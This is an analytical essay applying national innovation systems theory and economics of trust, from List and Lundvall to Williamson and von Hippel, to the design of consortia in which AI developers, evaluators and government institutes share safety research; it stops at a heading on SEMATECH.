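# National innovation systems as a model for consortia that share frontier AI safety research

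## What innovation systems theory says about firms, universities and public institutes

A national innovation system is the web of firms, universities, public institutes and rules through which a country develops new technology and puts it to use. Economists began to use the term in the 1980s. Their central idea was that technical progress depends on the links between these organisations as well as on what each spends on research.

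A consortium that shares AI safety research might include three or four companies competing to build the most capable models, a few university groups and a government institute. Each would know things the others don't. They would have to settle what to share and in what form, who may join, and what happens when a partner uses a shared result to get ahead. Innovation systems theory seems to offer them a plan, since the economists who developed it spent decades studying how firms, universities and public laboratories learn from one another.

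### From Friedrich List to the OECD

The usual history starts in 1841 with the German economist Friedrich List and his book on the "national system" of political economy. List objected to Adam Smith's case for free trade because he thought free trade would only confirm Britain's dominance. Germany was trying to catch up, and List wanted its government to build transport networks and invest in education and training. He ranked "mental capital", the accumulated discoveries and improvements of earlier generations, above every other kind of capital. This account comes from *Innovation System Research*, an essay the economist Bengt-Åke Lundvall wrote in 2007 as a postscript to a book that had helped to found the field.

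The modern phrase comes from Christopher Freeman, who set up the Science Policy Research Unit at Sussex University. In 1982 he wrote *Technological infrastructure and international competitiveness* for an expert group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises its members on economic policy. It was probably the first paper to use the term, but it stayed unpublished for more than twenty years. Lundvall wrote of an "innovation system", without "national", in a 1985 study of how the makers and users of products learn from each other. Freeman then published the full phrase in a 1987 book on Japan. Lundvall edited a mainly theoretical volume on the subject in 1992, and Richard Nelson edited a collection of country studies in 1993. The OECD's *National Innovation Systems* (1997) introduced the idea to statisticians, who tried to count the links within these systems.

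Godin (2010) disputes this lineage in *National Innovation System*. He found no line of research running from List to the 1980s and concluded that later authors had claimed List as a forerunner to lend the concept "legitimacy and credibility". He traced it instead to Freeman's 1974 textbook, which renamed the economist J. K. Galbraith's "military-industrial complex" the "military innovation system". Freeman hoped it would be succeeded by a system in which national policy steered research towards social welfare. Godin also pointed to American industrialists who, from the 1910s, wanted universities and industry to work more closely together. If he is right, the concept began as an argument about what governments should get research to do, and academics made it an object of study only later. Freeman was asking who would see to research that the public needs when the producers have other priorities,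 which makes his question a closer precedent for AI safety than List's.

The founders of innovation systems theory never agreed on a definition of an innovation system. Nelson defined it as "a set of institutions whose interactions determine the innovative performance" of a country's firms. Lundvall included all the elements and relationships that interact in "the production, diffusion and use of new, and economically useful, knowledge". Nelson's approach focuses on research laboratories, universities and technology policy. Lundvall's also covers the factory floor, the sales department, the banks and the training system, because people learn in all of those places.

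Johnson, Edquist and Lundvall (2003), in *Economic Development and the National System of Innovation Approach*, attribute the split between the narrow and broad definitions partly to where their proponents lived. The Americans lived in a country with large high-technology industries, where contact with science is crucial. In a small country such as Denmark, most innovation draws on the skills of ordinary employees and on dealings with customers and suppliers. Frontier AI looks like the American case, so the narrow definition would suggest a consortium of research laboratories, but the Danish evidence gives some reason to hesitate about that design.

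### How knowledge moves between organisations

Both camps rejected what they called the linear model of innovation, in which scientists discover something, engineers turn it into a product and a firm sells it. Under that model, a government that wants more products need only fund more science. The OECD objected that ideas can start at any stage, including marketing and use, and that knowledge also flows from later stages to earlier ones.

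Part of the evidence came from the Sappho study, which researchers at Freeman's unit carried out in the 1970s. They paired innovations with similar main characteristics, one successful and one failed, and compared the organisations behind them. According to Lundvall's summary, the failures tended to come from firms that had little contact with suppliers and customers and whose departments worked in isolation from each other. The pairing holds the type of product roughly constant, but it can't show that contact caused the success, since a promising product may attract more attention from customers.

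Lundvall reasoned that in a market of strangers who meet once to exchange goods for money, producers would never find out what users need, and users could not judge a new product. Since new products appear all the time, he concluded that most real markets contain lasting relationships between producers and users, held together by some mixture of trust, loyalty and power.

The OECD sorted the traffic between organisations into four knowledge flows:

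- **Between firms:** mainly joint research and other technical collaboration, along with informal contacts that are harder to observe.
- **Between firms, universities and public research institutes:** joint projects, shared patents, papers with authors from both sides, and looser ties.
- **Diffusion of technology:** firms adopt methods that others invented, often by buying machinery and equipment that contain them.
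- **Movement of people:** technical staff change jobs within and between the public and private sectors.

These flows are hard to count. One database in Maastricht recorded nearly 13,000 cooperation agreements involving more than 6,000 parent companies. Researchers compile such databases from newspapers, trade journals and annual reports. The OECD warned that this method gives only a rough picture, distorted by reporting habits. A tally of announced partnerships between AI companies would have the same problem.

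Firms that cooperate seem to innovate more. In Norway and Finland, new products made up a larger share of sales among firms in cooperative ventures, and German studies found a similar pattern in most industries. The OECD noted that other factors may have contributed to the Nordic result. Strong firms are attractive partners, so some of the advantage may predate the cooperation.

Two kinds of knowledge move along these channels. Codified knowledge has been written down, in a paper, patent, dataset or piece of code, so it can travel without its author. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people carry with them and cannot fully write down. *The Learning Economy and the Economics of Hope* (Lundvall, 2016) distinguishes four types of knowledge. Know-what (facts) and know-why (principles) can come largely from books, lectures and databases. Know-how comes from practice, typically beside somebody who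 already has it, and know-who, the knowledge of whom to ask, comes from dealing with people.

Written and unwritten knowledge depend on each other. A manual may be useless to anyone but a skilled worker, and a scientific paper means little to a reader without training in the field. Writing knowledge down does not always spread it either, since a group can adopt a code that only its members understand. Organisations that plan to share research may therefore need to do more than exchange documents. Suppose one company publishes its procedure for testing whether a model deceives its users. Another company can download the procedure but may still lack the experience to tell a real sign of deception from a quirk of the test. The quickest way to get that experience is probably to work alongside the people who designed the test.

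Tacit knowledge is also the main reason the theory concerns *national* systems. People who share a language, norms and a professional culture can more easily pass on know-how they can't fully put into words. *The 'National System of Innovation' in Historical Perspective* (Freeman, 1995) argues that national schools, industrial relations and scientific institutions remained fundamental even as international links grew. Lundvall agreed, but conceded that science-based fields were becoming international fastest because their knowledge is easier to formalize. AI research is science-based, so national borders probably matter less to it than to Danish furniture or farm machinery.

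### Two ways of learning, and a survey of Danish firms

The distinction between written and unwritten knowledge led to a second distinction, between two modes of learning. Science-based learning (STI, for "science, technology and innovation") relies on research departments, trained scientists and contact with universities. It produces explicit knowledge, because researchers have to document their results for colleagues and patent offices. In the other mode, learning by doing, using and interacting (DUI), employees solve problems as they arise and remember the solutions, and customers report what goes wrong in use.

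Adam Smith had already described both. His example of the second was a boy whose job was to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine. The boy noticed that a string tied to another part of the machine would do the work for him, and went off to play with his friends.

Morten Berg Jensen, Björn Johnson, Edward Lorenz and Lundvall tested how much each mode contributes, in a study reprinted in Lundvall's collection. They surveyed managers at Danish private firms in 2001 and received 2,007 usable replies, a response rate of 29 per cent. In 2004 they used a second questionnaire to ask for more detail on science-based learning, and they took information on staff from official registers. They had complete data for 692 firms.

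The researchers described each firm with ten yes-or-no indicators. Three represented science-based learning: spending on research and development, cooperation with researchers at universities or institutes, and employing scientifically trained staff. Seven represented learning by doing, using and interacting, including interdisciplinary work groups, systems for collecting employees' suggestions, and closer cooperation with customers. The researchers then used a statistical method that looks for typical combinations of answers to sort the firms into four groups, and examined which groups had been more likely to bring a new product or service to market between 1998 and 2000.

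| Group of firms | Share of the 692 firms | Odds ratio for a new product or service | Odds ratio with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak in both modes | 40.5% | 1 (baseline) | 1 (baseline) |
| Strong in science-based learning | 11.0% | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Strong in doing, using and interacting | 29.7% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Strong in both | 18.8% | 7.8 | 5.1 |

The gap between the two single-mode groups almost disappears after controlling for a firm's industry, size and ownership, and for whether it makes standard or customised products. This is largely because the science-based group contained many high-technology manufacturers, which launch more new products anyway. The firms that combined both modes stayed well ahead even with these controls.

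Odds ratios are easy to misread, and the study's own text mistakenly treats one as a ratio of probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 per cent of the weak firms launched something new. Their odds would be 0.3 divided by 0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 7.8 gives odds of about 3.4, which corresponds to a probability of 77 per cent. This is a large increase, but to about two and a half times the baseline probability rather than eight times.

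The survey has other limits. Most of the new products were modest: three quarters already existed on both the Danish and the foreign market, and only 6 per cent of the firms had launched anything new to the world. The second questionnaire came several years after the products, so some firms may have formed their links with scientists after they succeeded. More important for a consortium, none of the ten indicators concerns cooperation with a competitor. Eight describe what happens inside a single firm, and the other two concern customers and academic researchers. The survey is good evidence that research spending works better in an organisation that also learns from practice, but it does not show whether rivals can learn from each other.

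Even so, the result matters for AI safety, because a consortium that only circulates papers would support science-based learning and neglect other kinds. A company presumably learns much of what it knows about its models' failures from running them for millions of users, and from the engineers who deal with the complaints.

### The charge of vagueness

The concept has been criticized almost since it was introduced. *National systems of innovation* (1993) noted that it still lacked a definition, a theoretical basis and precise measurement. In the subtitle of *National innovation system* (2002), Miettinen asked whether the term was a scientific concept or political rhetoric. According to Lundvall, Miettinen found the concept vague and problematic as it passed back and forth between academics and policymakers. Eriksson, in *Innovation and the Vocabulary of Governance*, had nearly the opposite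 worry, that such ideas lose their openness once somebody defines them for policy purposes.

Johnson and colleagues quote a 2002 OECD publication that reported a more practical concern among policymakers, that the approach had "too little operational value". They partly agree, because they think nobody can specify an optimal innovation system. A government can compare its arrangements with Finland's or Korea's, but the theory contains no ideal to measure any of them against.

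One of those co-authors, Charles Edquist, wanted to fix this with a more rigorous approach, in which researchers would list the ten activities that make up an innovation system and study the causes of each. Lundvall thought this a step backwards. He replied that the list may help managers as a checklist, but it separates things that work together, since innovation grows out of research and the building of skills. He was also not troubled by the criticism that the concept is not a proper theory. He sees it as a "focusing device" that draws attention to relationships standard economics leaves out. He thinks a general theory that ignored time and place would be less useful, because the link between research and growth differs from country to country.

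Lundvall's own complaint was that policymakers used the concept too narrowly. They had adopted the vocabulary of innovation systems but kept subsidising research in high-technology industries, much as the linear model would have recommended. They then puzzled over the "European paradox", the supposed fact that Europe is strong in science and weak in innovation. Lundvall saw no paradox, because he thought countries that pay for science and neglect learning in and between firms should expect disappointing results.

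This is a fairly convincing defence of the concept as a way to explain economic history, but a weaker one for anyone who wants to build an innovation system. Lundvall himself observes that most of the literature describes systems that grew up over decades, largely unplanned, and that building one deliberately calls for a different emphasis. He also admits that the stress on learning together can give "a too rosy picture", because it underestimates conflicts over income and power. Both points matter for AI companies, which would be setting up a consortium deliberately while competing commercially. They can use the theory to identify which links to examine, but to design each link, such as joint research or staff exchange, they would need evidence specific to it.

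### The organisations in AI safety

Such a consortium would consist of universities and three other types of organisation. *Frontier developers* are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Government AI institutes* are public bodies that test or study advanced AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), which describes these bodies under their earlier names, found them fairly collaborative in their research and reported that the American institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on safety research, testing and evaluation. *Independent evaluators*, such as the nonprofit METR, are outside organisations that test the developers' models or examine their safety practices.

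Like the innovation system, safety research has a narrow and a broad meaning. Narrowly, it covers technical work on models: tests for dangerous abilities, training methods that make a model behave as its developers intend, tools for understanding its internal workings, and monitoring of what it does. The broad meaning also includes the people and organisations around the model. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report on "system safety", an approach that "applies both engineering and management principles to identify and control hazards" over the whole life of a system. A consortium that used the broad meaning would have to share experience of operating models, including mistakes, and companies are likely to find that harder to share than a technical paper.

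Nobody appears to have applied innovation systems theory to AI safety research at any length, and the nearest work in AI governance starts from other ideas. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) includes a proposal for an international safety project with its own computing power, engineers and access to models, and it lists "tighter information flows" among the benefits. But its economic argument is that safety is a public good, which markets may underfund. Innovation economists wanted to go beyond this market-failure reasoning. According to a literature survey by the Dutch research institute CPB, the main policy implication of the innovation systems concept is that it gives governments a broader basis for action than market failure alone. If the problem is market failure, the remedy for too little safety research is more money, but an innovation economist would also ask whether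 the people who receive the money learn from one another.

The comparison therefore has to join two literatures that developed separately and do not fit together everywhere. The economists could count new products and see whether customers bought them, but nobody can count the accidents that safety research prevents. The user–producer relationship carries over more easily. An evaluator that designs a test is the producer of safety knowledge, and a developer that runs the test on its own model is the user, who finds out where the test fails. Whether the developer reports those failures, when doing so would reveal something about an unreleased model, depends on what it expects the evaluator to do with the information.

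## How trust lets organisations exchange knowledge

A developer that shows an evaluator the failures of an unreleased model is in much the same position as a factory owner who can get a machine maker's help with a problem only by revealing how the factory works. Lundvall (1985), in *Product Innovation and User-Producer Interaction*, built a theory of innovation on this situation. He asked how firms that could easily cheat one another manage to exchange technical knowledge. Part of his answer was trust, the expectation that a partner will not exploit what it learns, even where no contract could stop it from doing so.

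### From disclosure to trust

Lundvall starts from the premise that strangers in a market learn too little about each other to develop new products. A machine maker, for example, has to see what slows its customers' production and how well they handle the machines they already own. It also has to keep watching after delivery to fix faults.

Customers and machine makers both take risks when they share this information. A customer that lets a machine maker study its factory is more likely to get a machine that works, but the machine maker may pass on what it learns to the customer's competitors. The machine maker may have to explain a new design to convince a customer that it is better, and its own competitors may hear about the design. Complex equipment also ties the two firms together for years through installation, training and repairs, so the customer depends on the machine maker's future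 conduct as well as on the machine.

This leaves plenty of room for cheating. The machine maker can exaggerate its skills or promise services it knows it cannot deliver. The customer has less scope to cheat, because lying about its technical needs would spoil the solution, but it can pretend that it could easily build a substitute. Either firm can leak the other's secrets or use them to enter the other's market. Lundvall thought no contract for a new and complex product could rule all of this out, and that two opportunistic firms trying to write one would incur enormous haggling costs.

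Lundvall cited work by the economist Keith Pavitt indicating that most important innovations were products that one firm had developed for others to use. If all firms were opportunists, customers and machine makers would tend to merge, and most important innovations would instead come from firms solving their own problems in-house.

A supplier that merges with one customer also learns less from the others. Suppose a machine maker with ten customers buys one of them. The other nine are now dealing with a competitor, so they stop showing it their factories, and it knows less and less about what users need. This problem disappears only where there is a single machine maker and a single customer. The same argument applies to independent evaluators. If OpenAI bought an evaluator, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have good reason to stop giving it early access to their models, and it would soon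 know less about how frontier models fail.

Lundvall's answer was the "organised market", in which firms stay separate but know the firms they trade with. Professional customers talk to each other, often through their associations, so a machine maker that cheats one of them may lose the rest. It also loses the information it needs for its next product. Since customers often have only the machine maker's word that a new machine will perform, a reputation for honesty wins business. Lundvall believed these pressures produce codes of conduct, which may be "tacit and vague" but still limit how far a firm may oversell its products and what it may tell a partner's competitors. Firms also form lasting relationships with a few partners. These relationships make trust easier to build and are easier to end than a merger is to undo.

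Lundvall proposed this account but did little to demonstrate it. He had no records of firms punishing cheats. His main argument was that innovations made for outside users are common and that neither anonymous markets nor mergers could explain them. But he also noted that firms can lose customers by merging, which explains some of the pattern without trust. Two firms might stay separate to keep their customers and still tell each other as little as possible. He also accepted that power plays a part, since some large customers dictate to small suppliers, although he thought such dominance would be hard to maintain with no trust at all.

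### Williamson's case for safeguards

Lundvall was arguing against Oliver Williamson, an American economist who later won the Nobel prize for his work on why firms make some things themselves and buy others. Williamson assumed that people may be opportunistic, meaning that they pursue their own interest "with guile", for example by lying or by keeping to the letter of an agreement while violating its spirit.

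In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) restated the argument that simple contracts usually work well for generic goods, which either side could trade elsewhere. Two firms become dependent on each other when they invest in equipment or skills that are worth much less outside the relationship. No contract covers every disturbance, and when the stakes are high one of them may stop cooperating. As this dependence grows, the advantage shifts from contracts to what Williamson called hierarchy, a single firm whose managers can settle disputes. A safety consortium would create some of this dependence, for example if an evaluator spent a year building tests around one company's internal systems.

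Williamson (1993), in *Opportunism and its Critics*, urged economists to stop using the word "trust" about commerce. He imagined a supplier who runs some risk in serving a buyer and charges a higher price to cover it, unless the buyer offers a safeguard. Many people would call the safeguarded deal a high-trust relationship, but Williamson thought the safeguard fully explained the arrangement, and wrote that "calculated trust is a contradiction in terms".

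He still thought that most people, most of the time, do business with little thought of cheating, and that safeguards exist to protect them from a determined minority. Besides merger, he recommended giving and receiving credible commitments, which are promises that the maker would lose something by breaking. A consortium member could, for instance, pay a deposit that it forfeits if it misuses a partner's data, or give an auditor the right to inspect its records.

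Lundvall replied that societies work hard to raise honest children, and that it is not obvious why they should turn out to be "professional liars". He also complained that Williamson's early work on innovation compared large firms with small ones and ignored what customers and producers tell each other. Johnson (2011), in *From user-producer relations to the learning economy*, described Lundvall as shifting attention from transaction costs to the benefits of learning.

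Lundvall and Williamson are closer than their dispute suggests. Much of Lundvall's argument is about calculation, since his machine maker stays honest partly because cheats lose customers. Williamson would count that as a safeguard. That leaves upbringing, tacit codes and a feeling of responsibility towards a partner as the basis for trust in a stricter sense. *Calculative trust, relational trust, and organizational performance*, a meta-analysis of 60 studies, found that both kinds of trust were associated with better performance, though by different routes, so the evidence does not force a choice between them. Calculative trust is easier to examine because it can be written as a formula.

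### When honesty pays

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose a company gains *b* each year from exchanging knowledge with its partners. It could cheat them once for an extra gain *g*. The partners would discover this with probability *q* and would then permanently exclude the company, starting the following year. The company values a benefit next year at a fraction *δ*, the discount factor, of the same benefit today. This fraction is low if the company is impatient or doubts that the arrangement will last.

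A company that cheats still receives this year's benefit, so it puts only the later ones at risk. Those are worth *δb* + *δ²b* + *δ³b* and so on, which adds up to *δb*/(1 − *δ*). Cheating forfeits that sum with probability *q*, so honesty pays when

*g* ≤ *q* · *δ* · *b* / (1 − *δ*)

With *b* set to 1, the table shows the largest gain from cheating at which honesty still pays, measured in years of benefit.

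| Chance of detection (*q*) | *δ* = 0.9 | *δ* = 0.7 | *δ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.2 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A patient company that will probably be caught cheating should refuse to cheat even for a gain worth seven years of cooperation, but if its discount factor falls to 0.5, a gain worth one year is enough to tempt it.

A company can have a discount factor as low as 0.5 without being impatient. Suppose it values next year's benefits at 95 per cent of this year's, and thinks there is a 47 per cent chance that the race to build advanced AI will be decided within the year, after which it would have no use for its partners. Multiplying 0.95 by the 0.53 chance that the race continues gives about 0.5. Williamson noticed something similar in declining industries, where an employer's concern for its reputation protects workers less once a plant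 is likely to close. A known end date would weaken cooperation even more. Nobody would fear exclusion in the final year, so everyone would expect cheating then, which removes the reason to behave well in the year before, and so on back to the start.

A race can also make the reward for cheating very large. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game, credited to Domingos and Han, in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development each round. Unsafe development moves a company forward 1.5 units instead of 1 and earns it more points immediately, but adds to its risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses the same payoffs and reports that two companies that always play safe can expect 59 points each, while two that never do can expect 68 each, reduced by the risk of losing everything. These totals imply that the prize for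 winning is 100 points and that a round in which both play safe earns each company 1 point.

The relative sizes of the payoffs in that game are useful here, although it concerns careful development rather than the sharing of research. Suppose a partner's secret would let a company take the whole prize instead of half, a gain of 50, while cooperation is worth 1 a round and the chance of detection is 0.8. Honesty would then be the better choice only with a discount factor of at least 0.984, which means the company would have to believe the partnership had less than a 2 per cent chance of ending in each round. Few people who talk of an AI race seem to expect it to last long enough for that.

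The game also shows that the benefit of cooperation depends on how much risk a company sees. Unless the risk of losing everything exceeds about 13 per cent, two players who both play safe do no better than two who both play unsafe. A company that thinks AI poses little danger will similarly see little value in shared safety research and will hardly worry about being excluded.

The low chance of detection may be a bigger problem than the race. When a machine maker oversells a machine, the customer finds out as soon as it fails. A company that borrows an idea from a partner's training method leaves much less trace, and can plausibly say that its own researchers thought of it. Withholding an embarrassing test result is even harder to detect, because the partners do not know that the result exists. At a detection rate of 0.1, even a patient company gains by cheating when the cheating is worth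 less than one year's benefit.

Harsher punishment on weaker evidence would not solve this. If an honest company also has a 5 per cent chance each year of being wrongly excluded, the limit of 7.2 falls to about 4.7, because honesty no longer guarantees the future benefits. Trust can also lower the detection rate. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) models trust as checking a partner only occasionally after it has cooperated for long enough. This strategy did well across a wide range of simulated dilemmas because it saves effort on monitoring. But a partner who knows when checks become rare can wait until then to cheat.

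Expulsion must also deprive a member of something it values. If a consortium publishes all its results, an expelled company can still read them, and loses only what isn't published, such as early warnings and help from people who have run the tests. Tacit knowledge is laborious to exchange, but it is also the easiest kind for partners to withhold. They must be willing to withhold it, however, and smaller members might hesitate to expel the developer whose models they most need to study.

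Even when the condition holds, partners may not be honest. Economists often study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both would do better if both were honest. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) notes that repeating the game with full information about past moves can sustain cooperation, but that mutual cheating is also stable. A company that expects its partners to cheat has no reason to be the only honest one. Partners therefore need some reason to expect honesty from the start. Lundvall's firms had an easier start than frontier developers would, because they were buyers and sellers rather than direct rivals.

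### What firms report about working with universities

Research on partnerships between firms and universities gives some idea of how trust works. In a 2009 conference paper, *Investigating the factors that diminish the barriers to university-industry collaboration*, Bruneel, D'Este and Salter surveyed British firms that had taken part in research projects funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public body. They approached 3,119 organisations, received replies from just under 20 per cent and analysed 503 of those replies.

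The researchers asked firms about two kinds of barrier. One was a difference in orientation. Firms complained that academics cared too much about pure science, worked without urgency or misunderstood what the firm expected. The other was trouble with transactions, such as disputes over patents and confidentiality, or university rules. Each firm also rated its trust in its university partners on four statements. The researchers counted how many of seven channels each firm used, from joint projects and consultancy to student placements, and took the length of its past collaboration from the research council's records.

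They then estimated how each factor was associated with the barriers, holding constant the other factors, firm size, industry and staff education. A negative estimate means the factor is associated with lower barriers.

| Factor | Differences in orientation | Transaction problems |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in university partners | −0.75 | −0.37 |
| Past experience of collaboration | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Number of channels used | −0.06 | +0.12 |

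The numbers can be roughly compared across factors, but they are not percentages, so −0.75 does not mean 75 per cent fewer barriers. Trust clearly has the strongest association with both sorts of barrier. The 2010 journal article by Bruneel and colleagues reports the same direction of association for each of the three factors.

Firms that dealt with universities through more channels reported more transaction problems, which is perhaps the most useful result for anyone designing a consortium. Bruneel and colleagues suggest that each extra channel brings in more administrators, who are cautious and may answer to different departments. Student placements, recruitment and training were associated with smaller differences in orientation, but contract research and other formal work showed no clear benefit of that kind. A consortium that adds a legal agreement for every new activity could therefore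 increase its paperwork without a matching gain in understanding between members.

Bruneel and colleagues surveyed each firm only once, so they cannot tell whether trust lowered the barriers or whether smooth projects created the trust. The same person rated both trust and barriers, and a manager annoyed with a university would probably give low marks for trust and high ones for barriers. One of the questions on orientation asked about a mutual lack of understanding, which is close to asking about trust again. The survey also left out every firm that had never joined such a project, including any that stayed away because they distrusted universities. Those firms would provide the most useful evidence on whether trust helps start a partnership.

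*Crossing the rubicon* (Tartari, Salter and D'Este, 2012), a survey of academics, similarly found that those who trusted their industrial partners saw lower barriers to collaboration, while those who collaborated in more varied ways saw higher transaction costs. Bstieler, Hemmert and Barczak surveyed both sides of 98 partnerships and found that the sources of trust change as a partnership ages. Frequent two-way communication matters most in the early and middle stages, according to the University of New Hampshire's *Research examines changing bases of mutual trust formation in university-industry collaborations*. Later, trust depends more on whether the partners make decisions in similar ways. This could be a problem for a consortium of companies and public bodies, whose researchers may get on well early on while their employers still make decisions very differently.

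### Trust between people and trust between organisations

Strictly speaking, only people can trust. Zaheer and Harris (2006) give a common definition of trust between organisations: an attitude that the members of one share towards the other. Two scientists can therefore trust each other completely even if their employers do not.

*The multi-level process of trust and learning in university–industry innovation collaborations* (Oliver, Montgomery and Barda, 2020) follows four partnerships in Israel, each between a university laboratory and a young company. A government programme paid for all four. The researchers conducted thirty interviews with the scientists and managers, some during the first year and the rest a year later. Every project began with respect between at least some of the scientists, but only one succeeded.

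The clearest failure was a water purification project. The university scientist had once taught the company's chief executive. They understood each other well, and the project relied on their trust in place of a full agreement between the two organisations. That trust was lost when another firm bought the company and replaced her. Her successor had no interest in the research, the payments stopped, and the two sides fell out over who owned the results. The contract did not say what should happen if the project broke up, apparently because nobody had expected to need such a clause.

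A software project failed more slowly. The university team was to develop the technology first and then hand it over to the company. Because everyone trusted each other, the company did not follow what was happening in the laboratory, which its chief executive later called a "black box". By the time the two teams had to combine their work, the university was asking for more money than the company had planned for, and the company could not do its share. The chief executive regretted never having visited. The company's approach was much like the strategy of checking trusted partners less often, and the outcome shows that this strategy can do harm even when nobody intends to cheat.

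The third failure was a drug project. Its partners signed their contract faster than any of the others and left many details open. An independent scientist, whom they knew less well, then fell out with the university professor over methods, and the work ended within months.

The successful project developed a medical diagnostic test. The partners met about every six weeks, before and after each experiment, and analysed the results together. Unusually, the professor who ran the university's side had also founded the company and was its chief scientist, so she hardly needed to build trust with it. Although the case is good evidence for regular meetings, it does little to show that separate organisations can learn to trust each other.

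Four projects are too few to show how often this happens, and people explaining a failure tend to blame the other side. Still, the water project is a plausible warning for AI. Researchers who move between developers, universities and evaluators often know each other well, and a consortium could easily start from their friendships. It would then need written rules for what happens to shared data and results when a company changes its leadership or strategy, as AI companies do fairly often. Williamson's safeguards are most useful during such changes, even among people who would never cheat each other.

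### When stable partners go wrong together

Lundvall thought that stable relationships could sometimes hinder innovation. Partners spend time and money learning how to communicate, which makes new partners less attractive even when they have better ideas. Habits of trust and dominance add to this reluctance to switch. He illustrated the problem with several Danish examples of what he called unsatisfactory innovations, based mainly on technical literature and interviews with experts, but did not offer them as proof.

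The best known example concerns dairies. Two large firms designed most of Denmark's dairy plants and kept making them more automated. Lundvall's group found the plants more expensive and less flexible than the dairies needed. Automation had made sense while it was worth replacing workers with machines, but the designers kept adding more long after prices had changed. The firms also sold much of the equipment, so elaborate plants brought them more business, although Lundvall suspected that their belief in automation mattered more. The dairies seem to have shared this belief for a long time. Eventually the largest dairy company learned to design its own plant, which looked radically different and which the company expected to be much cheaper to run.

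This had other causes besides trust. The designers knew far more about electronic controls than the dairies did, and a customer could change little once a plant was built. Lundvall thought the dairies would have corrected the mismatch earlier if they had bought their equipment jointly and employed more experts of their own. He found no clear sign of the same mismatch in wastewater treatment, where the buyers could draw on experts in a ministry.

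Joint control by the users is not enough, however. Denmark's local authorities bought their software from Kommunedata, a company owned by their national association. Kommunedata had more than 1,000 computing specialists, while most of the authorities had none. Its programs relied on a large central computer, and its income depended on how much of that computer's capacity it sold. Lundvall's group found that the programs were more centralised than either the technology or the users' needs required, yet about 80 per cent of the authorities accepted the programs they were given.

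AI developers who jointly own a safety test could end up in a similar position. If one evaluator designs the test and the members only run it, they may keep measuring the same dangers for years after the models have changed, and trust in the evaluator would make them slower to question the test. To notice the problem, some members would need enough expertise to build a rival test, as the largest dairy did with its plant.

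## Joint research among rival developers

Lundvall's account of trust depends on firms that need each other, such as a dairy and the company that builds its plant. Frontier developers need one another less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell similar models to the same customers, so a technique that one of them shares may help a rival take business from it. They therefore need a reason other than mutual dependence to do safety research together.

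Competitors in other industries have shared technical knowledge through channels ranging from phone calls between engineers to government programmes with budgets of hundreds of millions of dollars. Economists have a fairly good idea of when such sharing was worthwhile.

### Steelmakers who helped their competitors

A minimill is a small steelworks that melts scrap in an electric furnace. In the 1980s about forty American companies ran such mills, and they competed more directly as their plants grew and began to sell outside their home regions. Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, reported interviews with managers at eleven of these companies, mostly by telephone. He chose the four largest, picked six others at random, and added Quanex because people in the industry had told him it behaved differently.

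All the firms except Quanex said they traded know-how they regarded as proprietary. An engineer with a problem would ring somebody he had met at a conference, who sometimes worked for a direct competitor. The other engineer would refuse if the answer was vital to his own firm, but would help if it was merely useful and the caller seemed knowledgeable enough to return the favour one day. Some firms also trained a competitor's workers free of charge, or sent their own people to help set up unfamiliar equipment. Nobody kept a record of these exchanges, but most managers had clearly thought about whom they traded with and why. Chaparral, one of the largest firms, kept competitors out of its plant if they kept Chaparral out of theirs.

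These exchanges could be expensive. One firm earned an extra $140 a ton on a shape that no other minimill could roll. It apparently lost this advantage when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated its sales department.

Von Hippel used a small model to work out when such trades are profitable. Each of two firms has one piece of know-how that the other lacks. A firm earns *R* from a piece of know-how that both firms have, and an additional Δ*R* if the other firm lacks it. The table gives a firm's total in each case, with invented numbers for a minor improvement and a decisive one.

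| What happens | Firm's total | Minor (*R* = 10, Δ*R* = 4) | Decisive (*R* = 10, Δ*R* = 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms share | 2*R* | 20 | 20 |
| Neither shares | *R* + Δ*R* | 14 | 25 |
| It withholds and its rival shares | 2*R* + Δ*R* | 24 | 35 |
| It shares and its rival withholds | *R* | 10 | 10 |

A firm that shares its know-how loses Δ*R*, but gains *R* if its rival shares too. Both firms therefore benefit from a swap whenever *R* is greater than Δ*R*, as it is for the minor improvement. Each firm would still do best to take the rival's know-how and give nothing back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the swap depends on both firms expecting to trade again.

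Suppose the firms could make one such swap a year. Holding back once brings a firm an extra Δ*R*, and losing the partner costs it *R* − Δ*R* in every later year. Under the previous section's condition for honesty, with an 80 per cent chance of detection and a discount factor of 0.9, honest trade can survive until Δ*R* reaches about 88 per cent of *R*. With a discount factor of 0.5, the limit is 44 per cent. Detection should be fairly easy in this kind of trade, since an engineer who asks for advice tries it at once and soon knows whether it was any good.

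Von Hippel thought most know-how was minor, because a competent engineer with enough time and money could work it out alone. Engineers sometimes lack that time, however. Aerospace engineers told him and his students that they normally exchanged information freely with competitors, but stopped when an important government contract was coming up and resumed after it was awarded. Frontier developers release new models so often that they may almost always be in a similar contest.

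Von Hippel could not check what managers said about their own know-how trading, and their accounts do not show how much anybody gained from it. His pilot interviews in other industries suggested that trading was common among makers of waferboard, a type of wood panel, and rare or absent among powdered-metal firms. Quanex told him that secrecy was normal among makers of speciality steel, which it considered its real competitors. Habits can differ even within the steel industry, so trading among minimills is not enough reason to expect it among AI companies.

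### SEMATECH and the research it replaced

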